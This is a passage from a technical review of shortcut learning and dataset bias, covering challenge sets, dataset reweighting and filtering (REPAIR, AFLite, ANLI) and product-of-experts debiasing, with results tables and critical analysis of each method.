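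Scores depend heavily on the number of options. Slow-Only scored 6.31% on Mimetics with 400 options and 57.64% with five, so only scores from the same format are comparable. The two HAT measures also need to be read together. With 400 options, CLIP named the background's action less often than Slow-Only, but it also named the person's action less often, because more of its answers named neither. Among the five-option answers that named one of the two actions, 70% named the background's action for SigLIP2, 61% for Slow-Only and 51% for the larger InternVL3.

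Some backgrounds were much more misleading than others. When CLIP chose from all 400 actions, it answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the videos with a background from that class, but never answered "playing clarinet" for those with a background from clarinet videos. A weather map is distinctive, while people play the clarinet in many different places. A larger InternVL3 model named the person's action more often than a smaller one did, but named the background's action about as often. When given more frames, InternVL3 named the person's action more often and the background's less often, which suggests that it used some information from the movement.

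The wording of the prompt also mattered. When asked "What is the action being performed?", GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, named the person's action 39.14% of the time and the action associated with the background 51.40% of the time. Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, write 20 alternative prompts and revise them based on the results. One of the resulting prompts, which told GPT-4o mini to ignore where the video takes place, raised the first figure to 46.70% and lowered the second to 41.55%. GPT-4o mini could therefore recognise the person's action in some videos where it had previously named another. But several prompts with almost the same meaning left the first figure at about 40%, so telling the model to ignore the background did not reliably help.

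## Datasets rebuilt or reweighted so that the cue predicts less

A challenge set reverses the cue in the test data but leaves the training data unchanged. Researchers can also train the same models on altered data and compare the results. They can add examples that break the link between the cue and the label, choose a subject in which the cue predicts little about the label, or give less weight to examples whose labels the cue predicts correctly. If a model relied on the cue because it predicted the labels in the original data, training on the new data should make the model use other evidence.

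Most of these projects change the test data along with the training data. A lower score on the new test may mean that the model had relied on the cue, or only that the remaining examples are harder. An unaltered test set, or a direct measure of whether the model uses the cue, gives better evidence.

### A second picture for each question

To build VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues used an image-recognition network to find the 24 photographs most similar to the one paired with each question in VQA v1. A worker picked one of the 24 for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph. Zhang and colleagues had earlier balanced yes/no questions about clip-art scenes by having workers edit each scene until the answer changed.

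A model that ignores the picture has to give the same answer for both pictures in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong whenever the answers differ. For about 9% of the questions, however, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. Some questions have no second picture, including ones whose usual answer is nearly always true, such as what colour a banana is. Balancing still raised the entropy of the answers to each type of question, which measures how evenly they are spread, by 56% on average.

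Goyal and colleagues then trained the same models on the old and the new data:

| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on v2 (same size as v1), tested on v2 | Trained on all of v2, tested on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 41.47% | 43.01% |
| Network, question and image | 54.40% | 47.56% | 49.23% | 51.62% |
| Hierarchical Co-attention | 57.09% | 50.31% | 51.88% | 54.57% |
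| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling | 60.36% | 54.22% | 56.08% | 59.14% |

All four models scored six to seven points lower on the new test than on the old one, and the three that use the image dropped about as much as the one that doesn't. This is consistent with reliance on the question, but the new pictures were also deliberately similar to the old ones, which makes them harder to tell apart. The third column, where the models were retrained on the same amount of balanced data, is more informative. Retraining did not help the question-only network but added 1.6 to 1.9 points for the others, so the gain must have come through the image. For Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling, the gain came entirely from yes/no and number questions, where the old answers had been easiest to guess.

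The pairs also allow a more direct check. The Hierarchical Co-attention model gave the same answer for both pictures in 59.9% of the pairs after training on v1 and in 49.4% after training on v2. The share of pairs with both answers right rose from 13.5% to 17.7%. The new data reduced the repeated answers, but the model still gave them far more often than it should have.

### Actions that share a setting

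It is difficult to find a second video clip with the same background but a different action. Li and colleagues, in *RESOUND*, instead looked for a subject in which every action has the same background. They explain that collecting more clips would not help by comparing a dataset to a coin. Someone whose only coins land heads 30% of the time becomes more certain with every toss that all coins do.

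They measure the bias of a dataset D towards a representation φ, such as the objects in a frame, by comparing the best accuracy M that φ allows with the accuracy of guessing:

B(D, φ) = log [ M(D, φ) / M_guess ]

They used three fixed networks, trained to recognise objects, places and attributes of people in still images. They trained a linear classifier on each network's features to predict the action, and averaged its predictions over 25 frames of each clip.

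| Dataset | Classes | Objects | Places | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.31 |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.09 | 4.23 |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 2.92 | 2.98 |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 1.44 |
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.39 | 1.47 |

The Diving48 dataset contains 18,404 clips of 48 types of competitive dive, which differ in the take-off, the number of somersaults and twists, and the position of the body in flight. Nearly all the clips show a diving board, a pool and spectators. Crowd workers transcribed the labels from the information board shown before each dive.

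A bias of 1.48 means that object features are 4.4 times as accurate as guessing, which is about 9% accuracy on Diving48's 48 classes. HMDB51 has nearly as many classes, and the same kind of features reach about 47% on it. But the measure is misleading when datasets have different numbers of classes. KTH, an older dataset of six simple actions, has the same object bias as Diving48, but there it corresponds to an accuracy of more than 70%. With six classes, the bias can't exceed log 6, or 1.79.

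Diving48 also has some static bias. A standard video model trained only on still frames scored 16.77%, about eight times chance, perhaps because a single frame can show whether the diver is in a tuck or a pike. Optical flow alone gave 19.64%, and combining the two gave 20.28%. A network with convolutions through time improved from 11.51% with 8 frames to 27.60% with 64. Li and colleagues conclude that the longer course of the movement matters, which is plausible, but a longer excerpt also shows more of the dive.

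Scores on Diving48 stayed low at first. *Learning Discriminative Motion Features Through Detection* (2018) reports 24.1% for a model first trained to detect people's poses. *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (2021) reports that advanced methods had reached up to 80% by that year. Some of the increase may reflect better labels, since MMAction2's guide *Preparing Diving48* uses only the second version of the label files, for correctness.

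*Recur, Attend or Convolve?* also questions how Li and colleagues divided the clips. They spread each competition over the training and test sets so that neither would favour particular events. The test set therefore doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a dive at a pool it has never seen. If one event had mostly easy dives and another mostly hard ones, the look of the pool would be a cue in both sets.

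Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Representation Bias in Action Recognition*, object that Diving48 is small and narrow, and instead divided Kinetics by scene. They used a network to label the scene in each video, then trained models on 200 actions in common scenes for each action and tested them on the same actions in rare ones. TSN, a model that combines predictions from several parts of a video, scored 76.2% on the ordinary validation videos and 53.7% on the rare-scene videos. Videos in rare scenes may be unusual in other ways, so the scene may not account for the whole difference. Adding web images and videos, selected so that common scenes dominated less, raised the scores to 77.4% and 60.0%. More data of any kind might have helped a little, but the gain was about five times as large on the rare-scene videos.

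*RESOUND* also tried to make a less biased dataset by selecting classes from an existing one. Li and colleagues searched ActivityNet, a large collection of everyday activities, and selected hanging wallpaper, installing carpet and painting, which all take place in similar rooms. The bias of a class depends on which other classes are present, so they had to try every combination, and they ran the search only for sets of three.

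### How REPAIR measures bias and weights the examples

Choosing individual clips is more flexible than choosing whole classes, but it requires a measure that responds smoothly as each clip's influence changes. Li and Vasconcelos supply one in *REPAIR*. They fix a network φ that turns an input x into features, and train only a linear softmax classifier, with parameters θ, to predict the label y from them. R* is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that this classifier can reach:

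R* = min_θ average of −log P(y | φ(x); θ)

The label entropy H(Y) is the average loss from ignoring the input and predicting each label with its frequency p_y in the dataset:

H(Y) = −Σ_y p_y log p_y

Bias is the share of this loss that the features remove:

B = 1 − R*/H(Y)

Two equally common classes have an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the classifier's lowest loss is 0.2 nats, the bias is 1 − 0.2/0.693, or about 0.71. The bias would be 0 if the features carried no information about the label, because the loss would stay at 0.693, and 1 if the features determined the label, however many classes there were.

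If the classifier recovers the true probability of each label given the features Z, then R* = H(Y) − I(Z;Y), where the mutual information I(Z;Y) is the amount by which the features reduce uncertainty about the label. The bias B is then I(Z;Y)/H(Y). A linear classifier may not recover the true probabilities, in which case B understates how much information the features contain about the label.

To lower the bias, *REPAIR* gives each example i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and computes the weighted bias:

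V(w, θ) = 1 − [ Σ_i w_i log P(y_i | φ(x_i); θ) ] / [ Σ_i w_i log p′(y_i) ]

Here p′(y) is the weighted share of examples with label y, so it changes with the weights. The search for the weights is a minimax game that alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the classifier to maximize V, because only a well-trained classifier measures the bias accurately. The second adjusts the weights to lower V.

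Suppose a dataset has 100 clips of swimming and 100 of dancing. A pool is visible in 90 of the swimming clips and 10 of the dancing clips, and the features record only whether there is a pool. With equal weights, the classifier learns to assign a probability of 0.9 to swimming when there is a pool and to dancing when there isn't. Its average loss is 0.325 nats, so the bias is 0.53. The loss is 0.105 on each of the 180 typical clips but 2.303 on each of the 20 exceptions, so the next step shifts weight from the typical clips to the exceptions. The classifier then trains on the reweighted clips, where a pool is less informative, and its probabilities become less extreme.

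When a typical clip has one ninth the weight of an exception, a pool is equally common with both actions, so the loss is 0.693 and the bias is zero. If typical clips were weighted even less, a pool would start to predict dancing, the classifier would learn the new rule, and the measured bias would rise again. The classifier therefore has to keep training as the weights change. A drawback of the reweighting is that the 200 clips now have a total weight of only 40.

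Researchers can use the weights to build a smaller dataset by keeping the highest-weighted examples or those above a threshold, or by drawing examples at random with the weights as probabilities. Li and Vasconcelos weight the training and test examples together to keep the two sets alike, so the new test set also has fewer easy examples.

### Coloured digits

Li and Vasconcelos first tried the method on Colored MNIST, their version of the standard MNIST collection of grey handwritten digits, with colour added as a cue. They gave each digit from 0 to 9 its own average colour and drew the colour of each image from a normal distribution around that average. Colour identifies the digit when the distributions are narrow, but predicts it less well as they widen and the colours of different digits overlap.

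They trained a small convolutional network on the coloured images and tested it on coloured and grey ones. The better colour predicted the label in training, the lower the accuracy on grey digits, which came close to the 10% expected from guessing at the strongest settings. Accuracy on the coloured test images stayed high. Networks trained on less predictive colours did better on the same grey images, so the unfamiliarity of grey images can't explain the trend.

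Shape was always enough to identify a digit, but the network relied on colour anyway. This is stronger evidence of shortcut learning than most failures on real data, where the intended feature may be too weak or too hard to extract. However, colour was also an almost perfect predictor at the strongest settings, so this result alone does not show whether the network used colour because it was simple or because it was reliable.

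Dropping half of the images at random did not change the bias. Selecting images by their *REPAIR* weights reduced it and raised accuracy on the grey digits under every selection rule that Li and Vasconcelos tried. In this experiment they knew the cue and used colour itself as the representation, which is the easiest case for the method.

### Videos with fewer static cues

For real videos, the representation was still-image features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The lowest weights went to clips such as billiards with a pool table in view and harp playing with the parallel strings visible. Clips of people pushing, which are harder to recognise from one frame, got high weights.

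Li and Vasconcelos made smaller versions of UCF101, HMDB51 and Kinetics that kept 75%, 50% or 25% of the clips, chosen either at random or by weight. They trained and tested three models on each version: C2D, which classifies each frame separately and averages the predictions; TSN, which they gave the differences between frames; and I3D, which uses convolutions through time. The table shows how much less accurate each model was on the weighted versions than on random versions of the same size, averaged over the three sizes. A value of 0.2 means 20 percentage points.

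| Model | Average | UCF101 | HMDB51 | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.236 | 0.146 |
| TSN | 0.136 | 0.115 | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| I3D | 0.116 | 0.065 | 0.155 | 0.128 |

Li and Vasconcelos read these numbers as each model's dependence on static bias. The order makes sense, since C2D has no access to motion. But C2D is a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet training, so the procedure kept the clips that were hardest for C2D's initial features, which explains some of its larger loss. I3D had also trained on Kinetics beforehand, which makes its comparison with the other two less fair.

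C2D was more accurate than TSN on the full UCF101, but less accurate with half or a quarter of the clips, selected by weight. A ranking on the original dataset can therefore favor a model that uses still images well, even when the comparison is meant to find the better model of movement. The new ranking has the opposite problem, because the selection worked against still-image features.

A test on another dataset avoids this difficulty. Li and Vasconcelos trained I3D on the 12 actions that Kinetics shares with HMDB51 and tested it on HMDB51 without further training. They report mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well a model ranks clips of an action above other clips.

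| Share of Kinetics clips kept | mAP on HMDB51 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 61.48% |
| 75% | 63.45% |
| 50% | 63.06% |
| 25% | 63.24% |

The gain was only about two points, and removing more than a quarter of the clips did not increase it. Still, the model did slightly better with a quarter of the data than with all of it, although one would normally expect it to do worse. In 7 of the 12 classes, lower static bias went with better results, most clearly for hugging, somersaults and sword fighting, where transfer was poorest. In classes that already transferred well, removing static cues tended to hurt. Li and Vasconcelos suggest that the two datasets share those cues, so a model could keep using them.

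To test whether the models had also become more sensitive to the order of events, they ran clips from Something-Something through I3D forwards and backwards and measured the distance between the two sets of features. Something-Something includes actions such as opening and closing, which often differ only in direction. After training on the quarter of UCF101 with the highest weights, the average distance was 1.96, compared with 1.76 for the full dataset and 1.78 for random quarters. For HMDB51 it rose from 2.04 to 2.31, and for Kinetics from 3.67 to 3.83, while random quarters gave 2.08 and 3.59. Keeping 75% of the clips made almost no difference. A larger distance shows that reversing the video changes the features more, but not that the model uses the difference to recognise actions correctly.

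### Filtering inference examples

In natural language inference, AFLite serves much the same purpose as *REPAIR*. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a dataset of pronoun problems, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI. They first trained RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and used the model to turn every remaining example into fixed features. The filter then repeats four steps:

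1. Split the examples at random many times, and each time train a linear classifier on one part and test it on the other.
2. Score each example by the share of its test predictions that were correct.
3. Remove the examples with the highest scores, provided they are above a set threshold.
4. Start again with what is left, and stop when too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

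Unlike *REPAIR*, this uses predictions on held-out examples, and it discards examples instead of weighting them. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with features from three different models, and trained and tested models on the results:

| | All of SNLI | Random subset | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |
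| ESIM | 88.7% | 86.0% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

The random subset shows that having less data explains only about four of RoBERTa's thirty lost points. The hypothesis-only scores show that the filter removed many of the cues in the hypotheses, although it was given no information about them. But the filter also selected the test examples, removing those that a classifier with RoBERTa's features got right, so a large fall in RoBERTa's score was almost guaranteed. The size of the fall depends on the features. RoBERTa lost 13.7 points when the filter used features from ESIM, an older and weaker model, and 30 when it used RoBERTa's own.

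The human score also fell by ten points. It is based on the labels of the original SNLI annotators, so the filtered set must contain more pairs on which people disagree. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may discard examples that are simply easy. For example, "A man is sleeping" contradicts "A man is running", and a model that always gets this pair right has not necessarily taken a shortcut.

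HANS provides a fairer test because the filter did not touch it. Le Bras and colleagues used a milder filter that kept 182,000 SNLI examples, trained RoBERTa on them, and tested it on the HANS pairs where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment:

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
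| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Models trained on the filtered data did better than models trained on three times as much unfiltered data, and far better than models trained on a random subset of the same size. This is the best evidence that removing predictable examples changes what a model learns, although the constituent result had a standard deviation of 15 points across training runs. On other test sets the gains were small or absent. On questions about who did what to whom, the model trained on the filtered data scored 69.9%, lower than the 72.6% scored by the model trained on all of SNLI.

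The lost data mattered more with images. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet down to 40% of its size and tested a strong classifier on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The classifier scored 10.4% after training on the filtered images, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on the full dataset. Methods that train a model alongside a bias-only model avoid this problem because they keep every example.

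### Writing examples against a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built the ANLI dataset by asking people to write hard examples, instead of removing easy ones from an old dataset. Each writer received a short passage and a label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would get wrong. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model made a mistake, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.

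ANLI has three rounds. The first used BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. The second used several RoBERTa models also trained on the first round's examples, and the third used RoBERTa models trained on the second round's examples as well. The share of attempts that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second. It was 8.6% in the third, where the passages came from more varied sources. ANLI has 162,865 training examples, including those the model got right. The test sets have 3,200 examples, all of which the model got wrong.

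The BERT model from the first round therefore scores 0% on that round's test by construction. RoBERTa, trained on the same SNLI and MNLI data, scored 47.6%. As with the filters, the test is hardest for the model used to build it, and a low score partly reflects how the examples were selected.

The procedure removed the familiar cues but did not prevent new ones. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI's three rounds, no better than guessing. One trained on ANLI's hypotheses scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%. With the passages included, RoBERTa trained on ANLI scored 71.3% on the first round but only 43.3% and 43.0% on the other two, hardly better than without them. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the test sets, because RoBERTa scored 86% on MNLI with the same training data.

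On tests made by other researchers, adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its score for numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Scores barely changed on tests with misleading negations (from 61.9% to 62.2%) or misleading word overlap (from 67.9% to 67.4%), or on the hard SNLI examples (from 84.5% to 84.7%). The new examples seem to have corrected the weaknesses their writers happened to target. The writers often used numbers and quantities to fool the models, and these appear in 38% of a sample of first-round examples.

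*SEA-NLI* used GPT-5.2 to write pairs under rules against known cues, then filtered them. For example, GPT-5.2 could not make a contradiction just by adding "not", and hypotheses for the same premise could differ in length by at most four words. A classifier that counts words and DeBERTa-v3, a strong inference model, then labelled each pair, and GPT-5.2 rewrote every pair that either of them labelled correctly. Only 492 of 23,712 pairs passed the first round, and each of the next three rounds added about 1%.

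To check for remaining cues, the developers used simple rules that guess the label from word overlap or hypothesis length. The scores are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each label. The normal set contains pairs that passed on the first try, and the hard set contains rewritten pairs.

| Guess based on | Before filtering | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 56.95% | 54.09% | 39.66% |
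| Length of the hypothesis | 51.02% | 39.02% | 54.04% |

Word overlap became a much weaker predictor of the label in the hard set, but barely weakened in the normal set. Length predicted the label better in the hard set than it had before any filtering, which *SEA-NLI* attributes to the hard set's larger share of entailments. The same imbalance may have affected the overlap score, so its fall from 56.95% to 39.66% cannot be attributed to rewriting alone.

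The filter also assumes that, because DeBERTa knows little about Southeast Asian cultures, it could only have been right by using a shortcut. But DeBERTa may have understood some of the rejected pairs, or guessed their labels correctly. Because the filter keeps pairs on which DeBERTa disagrees with the intended label, it also favours pairs whose intended label is wrong. Native speakers who reviewed the dataset changed 8.89% of the labels.

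## Training a model alongside one that knows only the cue

Filtering a dataset throws away examples, and writing new ones is expensive. Researchers can instead keep the whole dataset and change how much a model learns from each example. The best-known method is the product of experts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) proposed it for this purpose in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, at about the same time as He and colleagues. The method needs no new data, but someone has to name the cue in advance.

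### How the product of experts works

Researchers first train a bias-only model, which sees only the suspected cue, such as the opening words of a question. They then freeze it and train the main model, which sees the full input. For each training example, they add the log-probabilities of the two models and turn the sums back into probabilities:

p̂(y | x) = softmax( log p_main(y | x) + log p_bias(y | b(x)) )

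Adding the two models' log probabilities and applying the softmax is the same as multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to one. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss of this product but changes only the main model's weights. At test time, researchers use the main model alone.

Clark and colleagues derive the product from the assumption behind the formal definition of dataset bias: once the label y is known, the cue b and the legitimate features g tell nothing further about each other. Then

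p(y | b, g) ∝ p(y | g) · p(b | y, g)
= p(y | g) · p(b | y)
∝ p(y | g) · p(y | b) / p(y)

The first and third lines use Bayes' rule and leave out factors that are the same for every label. The second line uses the assumption. If the bias-only model outputs p(y | b), the product is correct when the main model outputs p(y | g), the probability of the label given everything except the cue. This is the prediction researchers want at test time. Clark and colleagues leave out p(y) because the labels in MNLI are equally common, and because in visual question answering they want to remove the preference for common answers.

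The main model still receives the cue and can use it, but doing so reduces the loss less than in ordinary training. The gradient of the loss on the main model's logit for the correct label is p̂ − 1, where p̂ is the combined probability of that label. If the main model gives each of three labels a probability of one third, the gradient in ordinary training has size 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.9, the product also gives it 0.9, and the size falls to 0.10. If the bias-only model gives it 0.05, the size rises to 0.95. The main model therefore learns little from examples that the cue already explains and more than usual from those where the cue is misleading.

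In the earlier example with "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats", the bias-only model would base its prediction on "not", and the main model could learn to base its own on the meaning. The product of their probabilities would still predict contradiction, but the main model alone would correctly predict neutral.

A simpler method multiplies each example's loss by a weight, such as one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) raises this weight to a power, normally 2, and calls the result debiased focal loss. In the example with an undecided main model, the weights would be 0.01 and 0.90, and the gradient sizes would be about 0.007 and 0.60. These weights can only shrink a gradient, whereas the product of experts can also enlarge it.

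All these methods fail when the cue predicts the label perfectly. If the bias-only model assigns probability 1 to the correct label on every training example, the gradients are zero and the main model learns nothing. As He and colleagues point out, the only remedy is more information, such as new examples in which the cue is wrong.

### Three bias-only models for inference

He and colleagues call their version DRiFt, for "Debias by Residual Fitting", because the main model fits what the bias-only model leaves unexplained. They compared three bias-only models. The first was a BERT classifier that was given only the hypothesis. The second was given the words of both sentences without their order. The third used handcrafted features, including which words the sentences share, whether the hypothesis contains a negation, and how much the sentences differ in length.

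| Bias-only model | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| Hypothesis only | 61.8% | 52.5% |
| Words without order | 81.2% | 66.1% |
| Handcrafted features | 76.7% | 65.4% |

As He and colleagues acknowledge, the words of two sentences carry much of their meaning even without the order, so a score of 81.2% does not mean that cues determine four fifths of SNLI's labels. If the bias-only model learns something legitimate, training puts less pressure on the main model to learn it too.

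They tested this by adding a planted cue, the name of a label, to the start of each SNLI hypothesis, as in "contradiction and". In training, the name was correct for a chosen share of the examples (the "cheating rate") and random for the rest. In the test, it was always random. Models trained in the ordinary way were robust to cheating rates up to about 0.6 but lost about 20% of their accuracy at 0.9. DRiFt with the hypothesis-only model lost at most about 5%. It was still less accurate than training only on the examples without the correct name, a method that requires knowing exactly what the cue is. The hypothesis-only classifier had learned useful features of the hypothesis as well as the cue, and the main model did not fully learn those features. At a cheating rate of 1, every method did no better than guessing.

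The main test on real cues was HANS, in which each hypothesis repeats words from the premise but often does not follow from it. The table gives BERT's accuracy on MNLI and its F1 score for non-entailment on each part of HANS.

| Training | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| DRiFt, hypothesis only | 84.3% | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
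| DRiFt, words without order | 82.1% | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| DRiFt, handcrafted features | 81.7% | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

With handcrafted features, the score on lexical overlap rose from 7.8 to 70.9, while the MNLI score fell by 2.8 points. He and colleagues say these features work best because they capture word overlap, which the hypothesis-only model cannot. The last two columns support this, but on lexical overlap the hypothesis-only model did best, although it never saw a premise. Part of the gain must therefore come from something other than explaining away overlap. Chance may also have contributed, since the starting score of 7.8 may have been unusually low. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) reports that ordinary BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI five times, had an average accuracy of 38.9% on the non-entailed overlap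 pairs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points.

Weaker models lost more accuracy when the bias-only model used handcrafted features. On MNLI, DA, which ignores word order, fell from 72.2% to 58.8%, and ESIM fell from 78.1% to 68.9%. Once the bias-only model has accounted for word overlap, a model like DA probably has little left to learn.

The gains also did not extend evenly to other tests. One test adds an irrelevant phrase such as "false is not true" to its examples, which makes a model that relies on negation miss entailments. BERT's F1 on entailed pairs was 2.4 after ordinary training. It was 4.3 when BERT was trained alongside the model that uses handcrafted features, even though those features include negation, and 17.9 alongside the model that ignores word order. He and colleagues suspect that the added phrases also disturb the models in ways unrelated to the cue.

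### When the main model can tell that the cue is unreliable

The derivation assumes that the cue and the other features are independent once the label is known. To show what happens when this assumption fails, Clark and colleagues added two tokens to each MNLI hypothesis. In 80% of examples, the first token indicated the correct label with 90% probability and the last token was "0". In the remaining 20%, the first token was random and the last was "1". The main model received both tokens, but the bias-only model received only the first, so its input didn't show when that token was random.

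Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first token leads the bias-only model to give one label a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, that the last token is "1", and that the sentences themselves don't help. The product should then give each label one third, so the main model has to cancel the bias-only model's prediction by giving that label 0.06 and the others 0.47 each. At test time the main model is used alone, so it gives too little probability to the label the first token indicates. In the actual experiment, it gave that label an average of 22.5% when the last token was "1", below the correct value of about 33%.

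Clark and colleagues therefore let the main model decide how much to trust the bias-only model on each example. They call this version the learned-mixin:

p̂ = softmax( log p_main + g(x) · log p_bias )

The main model computes g(x) from its last hidden layer, h, as g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h)), where w is a learned vector. (This g is unrelated to the legitimate features in the derivation.) The formula keeps g(x) positive, so the model cannot reverse the bias-only model's prediction. When g(x) is 1, the result is the ordinary product, and when it is 0, the bias-only model has no effect. On the planted cue, g(x) was almost exactly 0 when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The overcompensation disappeared, and the indicated label got 34.5%.

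This lets the main model fail in a new way, by setting g(x) to zero everywhere and learning the cue itself. To discourage that, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss proportional to the entropy of softmax(g(x) · log p_bias). The entropy is highest when g(x) is zero, because all labels are then equally likely. For bias-only probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it falls from 1.10 when g(x) is 0 to 0.64 when g(x) is 1 and 0.16 when g(x) is 2, so the penalty pushes g(x) up.

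They compared the methods on this cue, which they call "Dependent", and on two simpler ones. "Indicator" is a single token that gives the correct label 80% of the time. "Excluder" is a token that gives the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules one label out. The table shows accuracy on test examples where the tokens are random.

| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
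| Ordinary | 69.36% | 68.06% | 63.23% |
| Reweighting | 75.44% | 70.36% | 69.81% |
| Product of experts | 76.27% | 77.33% | 71.85% |
| Learned-mixin | 76.29% | 77.80% | 75.75% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 76.77% | 77.90% | 75.79% |
| Ordinary, with random tokens in training too | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.86% |

Reweighting did little against the Excluder cue because the bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were nearly equal. The product still works because it uses the probabilities of all three labels. The penalty made almost no difference here, because g(x) didn't go to zero without it. It mattered much more on a reading-comprehension test with misleading sentences added to the passages. Without the penalty, g(x) averaged 0.13 and the learned-mixin scored 42.25, slightly below the 42.54 from ordinary training. With the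 penalty, g(x) averaged 5.16 and the score rose to 51.84.

### Results on VQA-CP and HANS

For VQA-CP v2, where answers common in training are rare in the test set, Clark and colleagues paired a main model, UpDown, with a bias-only model. The bias-only model's only input was which of 65 opening phrases the question began with.

| Training | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.18% |
| Reweighting | 40.06% |
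| Product of experts | 39.93% |
| Learned-mixin | 48.69% |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 52.05% |

The plain product gained less than a point. A question's opening predicts the answer well for some questions and badly for others, and the rest of the question often shows which. The main model may well have overcompensated as a result, as it did with the planted tokens. For example, "no" is the usual answer to questions that begin "Is this a", but it makes no sense as an answer to "Is this a photo or painting?" The learned-mixin set g(x) to 0.00 for that question and to 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?"

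Clark and colleagues had no suitable validation data for choosing the strength of the penalty, so they selected models on the test set, as earlier work had done. They call this "an important caveat". It applies only to the 52.05%, because the other methods had no setting to tune. All the scores are open to the criticism by Teney and colleagues that a model can do better on VQA-CP just by avoiding common training answers. Si and colleagues tested the version with the penalty, LMH, on other challenge sets.

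On HANS, the bias-only model used five measures of how much the two sentences' words overlap. BERT's accuracy over the whole test rose from 62.40% to 67.92% with the product, but to 69.19% with simple reweighting. It reached 64.00% with the learned-mixin, or 66.15% with the penalty added. Results varied a lot between runs, and Clark and colleagues suggest that the more complicated methods may add to the instability. On MNLI, accuracy fell by 1.3 points with the product and 0.7 with reweighting.

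Later work has also found a gain from the product. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) trained BERT on MNLI five times with each of several methods. The product raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 62.4% to 69.7% and lowered in-distribution accuracy from 84.9% to 83.8%. Several newer methods did better out of distribution, and the one they proposed reached 75.6% with almost no loss of in-distribution accuracy. The product did not help on separate stress tests, where accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.9%.

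### Removing the cue from the features

The product of experts changes what the main model gains from the cue, but the model can still represent it. Adversarial training is meant to remove the cue from the model's internal features. For natural language inference, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) adds a second classifier that predicts the label from the main model's encoding of the hypothesis. Training reverses the sign of the gradient that passes from this classifier back to the encoder, so the encoder learns to hide cues in the hypothesis as the classifier learns to find them.

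The first test of the adversarial method used an artificial task in which the premise and hypothesis are letters, and the pair is an entailment if the first letters match. In training, every entailed hypothesis had a "c" added. An ordinary model learned to look for the "c" and scored 50% on a test without it, which is no better than guessing. With strong enough settings, the adversarial method scored 100%. A product of experts with a hypothesis-only model could not do this, because the "c" is a perfect cue and would leave no gradient for training the main model.

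The gains were small on real data. After training on SNLI, the method improved accuracy on 9 of 12 other test sets, usually by less than two points. On the hard SNLI examples, accuracy fell 1.75 points from 68.02%. Belinkov and colleagues also chose the settings separately for each test set using examples from the same dataset, which isn't possible when the test data is unknown.

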